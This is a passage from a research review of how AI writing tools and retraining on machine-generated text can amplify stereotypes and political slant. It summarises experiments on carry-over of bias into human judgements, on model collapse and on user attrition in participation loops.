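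This carry-over is in behaviour, so it is more relevant to a feedback loop than a survey answer would be. But it appeared right after the advice, in the same task. The participants had also learned the rule only minutes earlier and had no other experience of the disease. Most people who write a message about a doctor have met doctors and read about many more, so their existing ideas about doctors may be harder to change.

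In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a program and then to other people. They briefly showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

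A new group of 50 people then worked with this program. They judged each group of faces, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. The researchers were mainly interested in the first judgement, which people made before seeing the program's answer for those faces. People answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the program and 61.4% of the time by the last of six blocks of trials. Those who worked with another person's answers instead showed no significant change. The program's more consistent bias explains part of this difference, and so does telling people that the answers came from a program. When the researchers passed the program off as a human, its influence was weaker, and the share of "more sad" answers reached 55.3% in the last block.

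The bias lasted from one judgement to the next, a matter of seconds, while people were still using the program. The researchers did not train a new program on the second group's answers, so they did not run another round of the loop.

Another experiment, by Glickman and Sharot, gives a rough clue about persistence. 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. They worked with three programs in turn, one of which overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. With this program, people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. With the other two, which were not biased in either direction, their estimates did not differ significantly from the baseline. The order of the programs varied, so about half the participants had already used the biased program when they reached a given unbiased one. If the bias had persisted fully in that half, the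 average with each unbiased program should have been about 1 point above the baseline. It was 0.5 to 0.6 points above, and the experiment was not precise enough to tell whether this reflected partial carry-over or none.

In their final experiment, the judgements did concern race and gender. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six individuals, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), was most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, some participants saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and 85% of those pictures showed White men. The others saw abstract patterns. Participants who saw the generated pictures chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. Among those who saw the patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

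This is good evidence that a real system's stereotyped output can change people's judgements immediately after they see it. Participants answered the same question just before and just after seeing the pictures, so part of the change may reflect what they thought the researchers wanted. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long the effect lasts.

### Three days later

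In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested people again after several days. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to search Google, and 423 completed the task. One group searched for pictures of people in 22 occupations and uploaded one for each. A second group did the same with written descriptions from Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

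People who had searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than the control group, by an average of 0.06 points in either direction. People who had searched for text did not differ from the control group. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster someone pairs men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. They took it again three days later. Both times, the picture group showed significantly more bias than the control group, and the text group did not.

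The longest delay in these experiments was three days, and the lasting effect came from pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues call their results on implicit bias suggestive, because researchers dispute how reliable the test is and its scores were less stable across their own studies. The contrast between pictures and text is also weaker than it looks, because the picture and text groups did not differ significantly when they first took the test (p = 0.09).

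The result for text doesn't rule out a lasting effect from a keyboard's suggestions. A news article can describe a profession without mentioning anyone's gender, and the descriptions that participants uploaded were much less gendered than the pictures, whereas a suggested "he" is as explicit about gender as a photograph. But participants spent the whole session choosing gendered material for one occupation after another, which is more concentrated exposure than most people get from a phone.

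How much a few days of persistence matters depends on how often someone uses the system. Suppose that one writing session shifts a person's attitude by an amount s, and that a fraction r of any earlier shift remains when the next session begins. After many sessions, the total shift settles at

total shift = s / (1 − r).

If an influence faded by half each day (an invented figure), someone who wrote with the system once a week would keep less than 1% of it by the next session (r < 0.01), so it would hardly accumulate. For someone who writes once a day, r is 0.5, and the total settles at twice the effect of a single session. For someone who writes five times a day at even intervals, r is about 0.87, and the total settles at nearly eight times that effect. An influence that disappears within a week could therefore still matter for a keyboard that people use all day.

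The formula exaggerates the effect when s is large, because it adds the same amount every time, while people have less room to move as they approach the system's own position. In the experiment with faces, participants' "more sad" answers reached 61.4% after hundreds of trials, not far below the program's 65%. No one has published a figure for r for stereotypes in co-written text, so we can't calculate whether the total would be large or negligible. Whether it would be enough to sustain a whole loop also depends on what text reaches readers and later models.

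### Borrowed words

Researchers might be able to detect a lasting influence without a survey by tracking vocabulary. Chatbots use some words, such as "delve", far more often than people used to. If these words became more common in unaided speech or writing, people might be picking them up from chatbots.

If a word that chatbots favor becomes more common in speech, that alone would not prove that their influence lasts after the writing is done. Speakers may be reading from notes that a chatbot helped to write, so their speech is not really unaided. The word may also have been spreading before chatbots appeared, and the models may have learned it from that trend. Comparing the word with its synonyms before and after a chatbot's release would help to separate the chatbot's effect from the earlier trend. Spontaneous conversation would be better evidence than lectures because nobody drafts it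 in advance. Even then, a speaker might have learned the word from a colleague. If the colleague got it from a chatbot, that would still count as influence, but it would have reached the speaker through other people rather than through the speaker's own writing habits.

Researchers could learn more about whether the influence lasts by giving a randomly chosen half of a group a writing assistant for several weeks, taking it away, and comparing what both halves write unaided. The 1.65-fold increase that Bhat and colleagues found in self-typed text doesn't show this, because suggestions were still appearing as participants typed. The experiment would also need to measure stereotypes separately from style, since a person can start using the word "delve" without changing how they picture a doctor.

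## What happens when the resulting text trains the next model?

Even if a keyboard stops influencing a writer once the message is written, someone may post the message online, and a developer may collect it to train a new model. Most experiments on this retraining loop leave people out. In them, one model writes text, the next model learns from it, and researchers track what changes over several rounds.

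Researchers look for two kinds of damage when models train on machine-generated text. One is bias amplification, and the other is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models that train repeatedly on model output. If bias can grow without collapse, developers who watch only for collapse will miss the growing bias.

### Machine-only, mixed and co-written text

When a model learns only from its predecessor's output, chance alone can reduce variety. Suppose one in every 1,000 biographies describes a male midwife, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 new biographies. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them describes a male midwife. If that happens, the next model's training data contains no male midwives, and the model is unlikely to write about any. Rare cases disappear first, including people who are unusual in their profession.

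Fresh human text can bring back cases that have disappeared from machine-generated text, such as male midwives. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested how much this helps. They trained a small model from scratch for 50 rounds on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a program can check exactly. When each model learned only from the previous model's output, variety fell until the model produced essentially one expression by round 39. When machine output replaced only a tenth of the data in each round, variety fell by 68% over the 50 rounds. Variety still fell, but much more slowly, when the dataset kept growing and a tenth of each addition was fresh data.

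Accuracy improved while the model was collapsing. In the machine-only case, the share of true expressions dropped by about 20% at first, then reached 100% by round 6, so a developer who tested only for correctness would have concluded that the model was getting better.

Briesch and colleagues conclude that fresh data can slow the loss of variety but not stop it. This may be too pessimistic, because nine-tenths of the data they added was machine-generated, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which pushes the text a little further towards likely choices in every round. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* cites later work in which retaining enough human data prevented collapse.

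Co-written text is harder to rebalance because human and machine writing appear in the same sentences. When each document comes from either a person or a machine, a developer who can tell them apart can change the proportions. The human contribution to co-written text also does not necessarily correct the model's bias. If writers reject suggestions of women more often than suggestions of men, as Baumler and Daumé's participants did, a model trained on their stories may learn a stronger stereotype than the previous model's suggestions showed.

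### How much of the web is machine-written?

How much of the web is AI-generated depends on whether one counts new pages or all pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

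Training data also include older pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of all crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They sampled 5.1 million pages in every language from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes partly by using pages from before 2022. Hardly any of those pages could be machine-written, so nearly every one that a detector flagged was a false alarm.

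In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors, but did not correct the detector's results, which may explain part of the difference. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so Pew's restriction to English does not explain it. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the Pew figure was 35%, close to the Internet Archive result, but Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample.

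The corrected 24% is the best available estimate for the web as a whole, but the share in a model's training data may be higher or lower. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the most connected part. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text.

None of these studies measured stereotypes. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages resembled one another more in meaning than other pages did, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant evidence that writing styles on the web were becoming more uniform as AI text spread. The detectors rely on patterns typical of chatbot prose, so they probably miss a story whose author merely accepted a keyboard's suggestion of "he".

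### Sampling, or always picking the likeliest word

Whether a bias grows in the retraining loop depends partly on how the model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photographs of female healthcare workers that give no clue whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. In the existing data, 67% are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". Once it has labelled as many photographs as the original data contained, the share labelled "nurse" rises to 83%. A model that samples, choosing labels at random in the proportions it has learned, keeps the share at 67%.

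The same arithmetic applies to pronouns. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 human-written sentences about doctors, 70% with "he" and 30% with "she". In the mixed version, each round adds 500 new human sentences with the same 70/30 split and 500 machine-written ones. In the machine-only version, each model's output replaces all earlier text. The table shows the share of training sentences with "he", assuming each model learns the proportions exactly.

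| How the model chooses | Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples faithfully | Either | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Samples at temperature 0.8 | Mixed | 70% | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Samples at temperature 0.8 | Machine-only | 70% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Always picks the likeliest | Mixed | 70% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Always picks the likeliest | Machine-only | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

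The faithful sampler stays at 70% only on average, since chance can still move the share up or down. In the mixed version, a model that always picks the likeliest pronoun never pushes the share above 85%, because half of the text added each round is written by people. But the model writes "he" every time from the first round, so its users would see no female doctors even though the training text contains many.

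Taori and Hashimoto turned this idea into a general limit. Let m be the number of new human examples in each round, k the number of machine-made ones, and δ (delta) the largest difference between a model's bias and the bias of the data it learned from. They prove that the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

δ × (m + k) / m.

To derive the limit, let b be the eventual difference. After many rounds, machine-made examples make up k / (m + k) of the data, so the data differ from the human original by b × k / (m + k). The model adds an error of up to δ, so at the limit b = δ + b × k / (m + k), which gives b = δ × (m + k) / m. If δ is one percentage point and the two kinds of example are equally common, the bias can shift by at most two points. With nine machine-made examples for every human one, it can shift by up to ten. With no new human examples, the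 formula sets no limit.

Experiments broadly supported the theory. In an image-labelling task where the theory predicted stability, the bias stayed within the limit. In a system that labels people's roles in photographs, δ was large from the start and gender bias rose quickly. A language model produced more toxic and repetitive text over the rounds, but the increase was much smaller with sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording.

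Some classifiers that always pick the most likely label behave like samplers. When a classifier fits its training data exactly, the labels it gives to similar, ambiguous pictures tend to occur in the same proportions as in that data. Taori and Hashimoto used this effect to stabilise beam search by deliberately overfitting the language model, training it until it matched its training text very closely.

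Faithful sampling only preserves what is already in the data. If 70% "he" is unfair, it will be just as unfair after 100 rounds. The limit also assumes that the new human examples come from the same source as the original ones. If users have picked up habits from the model, their unaided writing will bring some of the model's bias back into the data, and m will overstate how much independent human text there is.

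### Five rounds of biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests the retraining loop on stereotypes about occupations. The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. In each of the next five rounds, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies and the researchers trained on that set.

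They had the model write biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, it continued from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of each human biography, so about 52% of the average text was machine-written. In the few-shot version, it saw three human biographies from a profession and wrote a complete new one. They also used two training regimes. In the recursive regime, the model trained on the biographies it had written, so changes could accumulate in it. In the iterative regime, they returned to the same earlier model each round and trained it on the latest text.

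In the seeded version, as in co-writing, a person begins the text and a machine continues it, but nobody accepts or rejects what the machine writes. The opening also often reveals the gender of the person described, as in "She received her BS degree in Nutrition". The seeds therefore largely fix how many women and men appear in each profession, so a stronger stereotype would have to come mainly from what the model writes about them.

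To measure bias, the researchers showed each model human biographies that it had not trained on. It had to choose between the person's real profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the equal-opportunity gap is the model's accuracy for men minus its accuracy for women, in percentage points. The overall gap combines all 28:

gap = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₂₈²) / 28].

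Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight and treats an advantage for men the same as an advantage for women. The paper's appendix also includes a control in which the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies alone, for four further rounds instead of the five in the other runs.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |
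| Recursive, seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

In the recursive seeded case, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Nurses and attorneys account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. At the start, the model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses, and by the end the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, where the alternative was paralegal, men's advantage grew from 21 points to 49. But among interior designers, women's advantage shrank from 30 points to 21.

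### Did bias come before collapse?

The researchers claim that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. One such sign is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. In the recursive seeded case, it fell from 16.07 to 10.55. It also fell in the control, to 12.01. These drops don't show that the models improved, because the researchers measured perplexity on the text each model had just trained on, and machine-written text tends to be easier to predict. Perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether a model has deteriorated.

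MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, is a better test. In the recursive seeded case, the score fell from 42.14% to 32.08%; guessing would give 25%. The timing only partly supports the claim. After the first round, the gap had grown by 2.7 points while the MMLU score had barely moved. Over the next two rounds, the gap stayed about the same while the MMLU score fell by more than six points. The largest jump in the gap came after that, when the model's general ability had clearly declined.

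The iterative seeded case fits the claim better. After one round, the gap had reached 17.51 with no drop in the MMLU score, and by the end the score had fallen only to 39.14%.

In the control, after four further rounds on human biographies, the MMLU score fell to 34.57%, almost as low as the 33.82% after four recursive rounds on seeded text. Most of that decline therefore seems to come from repeatedly training a small model on biographies, whoever wrote them. The gap, however, never exceeded its starting value of 13.18 in the control, while all 20 results for models trained on machine-written text were above it. This is good evidence that the machine-written text itself widened the gap.

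The evidence that the gap keeps widening from round to round is weaker. In the iterative seeded case, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. The gap then fell to 14.15 in the third round and rose to 18.34 in the fourth. The paper gives no margins of error, and with swings this large, a difference between two neighbouring rounds is weak evidence of a trend.

In the recursive few-shot case, the gap peaked at 18.82 and returned to 13.45, close to where it began. The model had probably not become fairer, since its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72% and its MMLU score of 24.63% was no better than guessing. Errors can shrink a gap. For example, a model that calls every attorney a paralegal has no gap for attorneys because it is equally wrong about women and men. The gap for attorneys fell from 44 points to almost zero, while the gap for teachers grew from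 under 1 point to 25.

Other measures of bias also give a mixed picture. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two nearly identical sentences. In the recursive seeded case, this share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%, although the paper describes it as generally increasing. Another score, which measures how unevenly the model treats stereotyped statements about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. The control did not include that score, so some of the increase may come from the repeated training. The gap between the probabilities the model assigned to women's and men's biographies grew almost as much in the control as in the recursive regime.

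In this one small model, a single round of training on machine-written biographies widened the equal-opportunity gap before the model's general ability declined. The experiment does not show that the gap would keep growing with every further round.

### Political slant and disappearing faces

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tried to separate bias from collapse by studying political slant. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article from the title and successive 64-token blocks of the original, predicting what came after each block. They trained the next model only on these versions and continued the process for ten rounds. They used a classifier trained on real news articles to estimate which way each version leaned.

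Before any of this training, the classifier judged 46.8% of GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. It peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of machine-written text, then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at around 35%, so left-leaning ones must have almost disappeared. In one example, the original article's "undocumented immigrant" became "illegal immigrants" in the first model's version and in all later ones.

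The writing also became repetitive, and by the tenth round it was largely incoherent. Perplexity still kept falling, as it did with the biographies. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so perplexity can improve while the text gets worse.

The team then tried three ways of preventing collapse: overfitting the model (as Taori and Hashimoto had done), keeping some human articles in every round, and keeping the text from earlier rounds. Bias could still grow even when these methods controlled collapse. Keeping human articles prevented both problems when the original articles were politically balanced. It didn't stop bias from growing when the first model had learned only from centrist articles, so retained human text can hold a model only to the slant that text already has.

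Wang and colleagues also found that, across 66 versions of the model, the neurons that changed along with bias were largely different from those that changed along with text quality. This is further evidence that the two problems have separate causes, but it is a correlation, so it does not prove that those neurons cause either problem.

The political shift may not be the same size in ordinary chatbots. To make the experiment reproducible, the researchers had GPT-2 generate text without random sampling, the condition under which Taori and Hashimoto would expect bias to grow most. The classifier was trained on real news, so its labels may be less reliable on degraded text.

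In a more drastic example, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a series of image generators, each on the previous one's pictures, and a series of classifiers, each on the previous one's labels. When both processes ran together on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. They also found that such loops can create unfairness even when the original dataset is unbiased.

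Their remedy draws on algorithmic reparation, an approach that uses models to redress past discrimination and does not take existing data as the truth. It can even mean abandoning a system. For their simulations, the team developed STAR, which selects training batches that represent people at the intersection of several groups, such as race and gender. This reduced the disparities between groups.

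STAR's aim conflicts with faithfulness because a reparative model deliberately departs from a 70/30 split that a faithful one would preserve. Developers therefore have to decide whether the original split is worth keeping. STAR also depends on knowing which groups each example belongs to, which is harder to determine for a co-written story than for a labeled photograph. No method of selecting examples can restore a group that has already disappeared from the data.

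### When people choose which outputs survive

These experiments fed a model's output into the next round of training without human selection. In ordinary use, people keep some suggestions, delete others, and post the drafts they prefer. This selection can create a bias even if the model samples faithfully.

The hypothetical keyboard from the beginning of this report suggested "he" and "she" in the same proportions as its training text, but writers kept its "he" suggestions one and a half times as often as its "she" suggestions. That multiplies the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.5 in every round of training. If each new model trained only on the resulting text, the share of "he" would approach 100%.

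Earlier research mostly assumed that people's preferences stay fixed, in which case the model gradually comes to produce whatever they like best. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the model change those preferences. In their mathematical model, users see several outputs and choose one. The probability that they choose output x is

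P(x) = exp(τ × r(x)) / Σ exp(τ × r(y)),

where r(x) is how well x matches their current preferences, τ (tau) is how strictly they follow those preferences, and the sum runs over all the outputs on offer. The next model trains on the chosen outputs. Users' preferences then move a fraction β (beta) of the way towards the new model's average output, which is a simple mathematical version of carry-over.

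If the training data contain only chosen outputs, the loop can end with the model producing a single kind of output and users preferring exactly that kind. Any kind of output can become the only one if it has a large enough head start. The keyboard could end up suggesting only male doctors or only female doctors, with writers expecting whichever it suggests. Users surveyed at that point would say they were satisfied with the suggestions, but the suggestions would have shaped their preferences.

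Adding enough fixed reference data, such as human text from before the loop began, changes the outcome. The loop then has only one fixed point, a state that it reproduces from one round to the next, and reaches it from any start. Suppose half of the keyboard's training text in every round is human writing with equal numbers of male and female doctors, and the writers' acceptance rates stay the same. The share p of men then settles where

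p = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p),

which gives about 59%. The bias does not disappear, but it stops growing, and the loop would also return to 59% from a start of 99%.

It is unclear how much reference data is enough in general. Wei and colleagues prove a limit on how much one round can magnify a difference between two versions of a model. With τ = 1 and preferences held fixed, that limit guarantees a single outcome only if chosen machine output makes up less than about 0.7% of the training data. The limit covers the worst case, so real loops may settle with far more machine text, as the keyboard does at 50%. The team tested the theory by retraining image generators and GPT-2, but the value of β for stereotypes in writing is unknown.

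On the web, models also learn from one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on a mixture of human data, their own output and each other's, some of it selected by users. It proves that the pair settles into one stable state if both models receive enough human data in every round. The proof assumes a simpler training process than that of large neural networks, but experiments without that assumption gave consistent results.

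More selection by users always brings a single model's output closer to what they want, but it can do the opposite when two models train on each other's output. Suppose the users of one model choose stories with balanced characters. Those stories also enter the second model's training data, and some of the second model's output returns to the first. If the resulting change in the second model's output shifts the first model strongly enough away from balanced characters, extra selection can leave the first model further from its users' preferences than before.

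Zhang and colleagues measure success by how well the output matches users' preferences, which is not the same as fairness. If writers prefer male detectives, a loop that matched their preferences perfectly would produce more male detectives, and interference from a second model could make the stories more balanced.

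## What happens when badly served users leave?

In the participation loop, badly served users leave and stop contributing text. The retraining experiments did not include this effect, because any fresh human text always came from the same source. Researchers have analyzed the loop mathematically and simulated it, but they have much less evidence on whether people abandon today's writing tools because the tools serve them badly.

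### Two rounds of the loop

The founding result comes from Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their starting point is a user's loss, a number for how badly the system serves that person, such as the share of its suggestions that are wrong. In each round, the developer trains a model on data from the current users, who then stay or leave. For each group,

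next round's users = current users × retention rate + newcomers,

where the retention rate is the fraction of the group that stays. It falls as the group's average loss rises.

Suppose a keyboard has 1,000 users in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 200 newcomers join each group in every round. The keyboard gets 20% of suggestions wrong for both groups, and the share of users who leave equals the share of wrong suggestions. (All these numbers are invented.) Each group loses 200 people and gains 200, so nothing changes. Then the developer releases a new version that happens to suit A slightly better, with errors of 18% for A and 22% for B:

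A: 1,000 × 0.82 + 200 = 1,020

B: 1,000 × 0.78 + 200 = 980

The following version learns from a little more of A's text and a little less of B's. If its errors are 15% for A and 26% for B, the next round looks like this:

A: 1,020 × 0.85 + 200 = 1,067

B: 980 × 0.74 + 200 = 925

B's share of the users has fallen from 50% to 46% in two rounds. Even if the errors stopped changing at this point, the groups would keep drifting apart for a while. A group stops growing or shrinking only when as many people leave as arrive, which happens at

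long-run size = newcomers / (1 − retention rate).

That gives 1,333 users for A and 769 for B. Small differences in retention matter most when few people leave. For example, raising a group's retention from 90% to 95% doubles its long-run size.

### How a fair start turns unfair

Developers usually train a model to minimize average loss. Every example counts equally, so the larger group has more influence on the result. This does no harm if both groups need the same thing from the system, but if their needs conflict, the model fits the larger group better.

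Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that must choose one number for everybody. Users in group A want −1 and users in group B want 1. For a keyboard, the number might represent how formal its suggestions are. A user's loss is the squared distance between the number they want and the one they get, and the retention rate is e^(−loss). When the groups are equal in size, choosing 0 gives the lowest average loss. Everyone then has a loss of 1, and about 37% of each group stays for the next round.

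This fair state is an unstable fixed point. Suppose that each group has 1,000 users when the system is in balance, including 632 newcomers, and that in one round A happens to have 1,010 users and B 990. The best single number moves to −0.01, so A's loss falls to 0.98 and B's rises to 1.02. A then retains slightly more of its users and B slightly fewer. In the next round A has about 1,011 users and B about 989, so A's surplus has grown from 10 to 11. The loop gain, the fraction of a change in one round that passes on to the next, is about 1.1, and any gain above one makes small differences grow.

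The paper's general condition for this kind of instability compares two quantities. The first measures how strongly a change in the mix of users affects each group's loss, and in this example it is 4. The second is

(1 − ν) / (−ν′ / k),

where ν (nu) is the retention rate, ν′ is how fast retention changes as loss rises, and k is the number of groups. Here it is (1 − 0.37) / (0.37 / 2), or about 3.4. The fair state is unstable because 4 is greater than 3.4.

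More patient users would not necessarily help. If retention were e^(−loss/2), about 61% of users would stay in the fair state, but the second quantity would fall to about 2.6 and the loop gain would rise to 1.2. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers from both groups, which pulls the mix back towards balance. When a product keeps more of its old users, newcomers make up a smaller share of the total, so an imbalance lasts longer.

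Chance determines which way the balance tips. If it tips toward group A, the system ends up giving A exactly what it wants. Group B doesn't vanish, because newcomers keep trying the product, but each of them has a loss of 4 and less than a 2% chance of staying. The fair state is even more fragile if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, because the best single number is then the median, which jumps to −1 as soon as A has one more user than B.

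How far this applies to current language models depends on how much their users' needs conflict. In the example, everyone has to share one number, but a chatbot can write formally to one person and casually to another. To do this, it must recognise what each person wants and have learned both styles well. How well it learns each style still depends on who supplied the data.

### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

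Developers often can't monitor each group's loss directly, because they don't know who belongs to which group or don't know in advance which groups need protection. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which doesn't require this information. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they are. The robust method instead minimises the highest average loss across many possible reweightings of the data.

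One reweighting counts only the members of a single group. If the group makes up a tenth of the users, its members get ten times their normal weight and everyone else gets none. If the set of allowed reweightings includes this one, the worst-case loss can't be lower than the group's own loss. Keeping the worst-case loss low therefore protects the group, whoever its members are, and the developer only has to decide how small a group to protect.

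In practice, the method trains the model to minimise the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²,

where η (eta) is a threshold. Examples with a loss below the threshold have no influence on training, and the influence of the others grows with the amount by which they exceed it. If η is 2, a message with a loss of 1 counts for nothing, and one with a loss of 5 pulls on the model three times as hard as one with a loss of 3.

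The researchers compared ordinary and robust training in a simulation with two equal groups. A single rule could classify both groups' data accurately, but the best rule for either group alone was no better than guessing for the other. Ordinary training served both groups well at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust method, accuracy stayed at about 80%. The researchers also prove that a group never falls below the chosen minimum share if it supplies at least that share of the newcomers and the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round. They acknowledge that the condition on the loss is hard to verify in practice.

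The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to noise. Random letters and spam have a high loss under any model, so the method treats them as if they came from a neglected minority and gives them extra weight. An attacker could exploit this by submitting strange text. The problem gets worse as the group to be protected gets smaller, because the developer has to allow for more extreme reweightings. On the paper's scale, the necessary range is 16 for a group that makes up 20% of users and 9,801 for one that makes up 1%.

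The examples with the highest losses may also belong to no recognisable social group. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. They compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off group, and accept that objections to that principle, such as its extreme aversion to risk, also apply to their approach.

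### Autocomplete in two dialects

The same paper tested the method on text suggestions. The researchers used 366,361 tweets from an earlier project that had estimated whether each came from a Black or a White American, and they treated the two sets as African American English and Standard American English. They made five mixtures, in which African American English supplied 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained two bigram models on each mixture, one with ordinary training and one with the robust method. A bigram model predicts the next word from the previous word alone.

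They then collected 1,000 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant retyped ten tweets, all from the same dialect, on an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the ten models. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers counted a "yes" as a user who stays. They estimated the answers for untested mixtures and used the results in the update formula to simulate many rounds.

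Median satisfaction among people typing African American English was 4.0 with the robust method and 3.7 with ordinary training, and their retention was 0.85 rather than 0.7. Satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for Standard American English. By the long-run formula, this increase in retention would double the number of users from the minority group. Participants' comments suggest that they valued a completed slang word more than a completed common word. If so, the loss that developers minimise does not fully capture what makes people stay.

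This is good evidence that the choice of training method can change how useful a simple autocomplete system seems, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop. Participants copied assigned tweets, so those typing African American English did not necessarily speak it, and nobody was expressing their own thoughts. The satisfaction score measured how happy people were with the paid task, including an awkward keyboard operated with a mouse. "Retention" was a stated intention, and no one had the chance to leave and come back. The researchers simulated the long-run results because, they explain, running the loop with real users would have cost too much.

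### When model output fills the gap

Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that all the training data came from users. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined the participation loop with retraining on model output. In each round, a model responded to a set of prompts, and the next model trained on the responses. The share of prompts from a "disadvantaged" group shrank from round to round, to imitate users leaving.

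The researchers had no access to data on how real users behave, so the group shrank on a fixed schedule, however well or badly the model performed. The groups were also kinds of text, with no people involved. In the news task, the model continued articles from left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets. The left-leaning articles were the disadvantaged group, and their share of the 5,000 prompts fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. (One passage of the paper puts left-leaning articles in the majority at the start, but that contradicts its other settings.)

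The team measured two kinds of bias. Preference bias is a tendency to favor the advantaged group's kind of content. In the news task, it was the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning, on a test set with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. Disparate bias is a difference in the model's accuracy between the two groups.

Preference bias rose when the researchers kept training the same copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on its own output, with the right-leaning share going from 55.9% to 71.4% in three rounds. With human-written articles in the same shifting proportions, it reached only 59.8%, so most of the increase came from training on the model's own output. When they restarted from the original model in every round, the difference was smaller (64.9% with machine-written text and 60.9% with human text), probably because slant could then build up only in the data.

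The paper concludes that preference bias grows faster when users leave, especially when training continues on the same copy. Its control casts doubt on this for the news task. The table shows the right-leaning share for Llama 2 7B, an older model.

| Prompts in each round | Left-leaning share of prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts reused | Constant | 58.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
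| New prompts | Constant | 58.0% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| New prompts | Falling | 58.0% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

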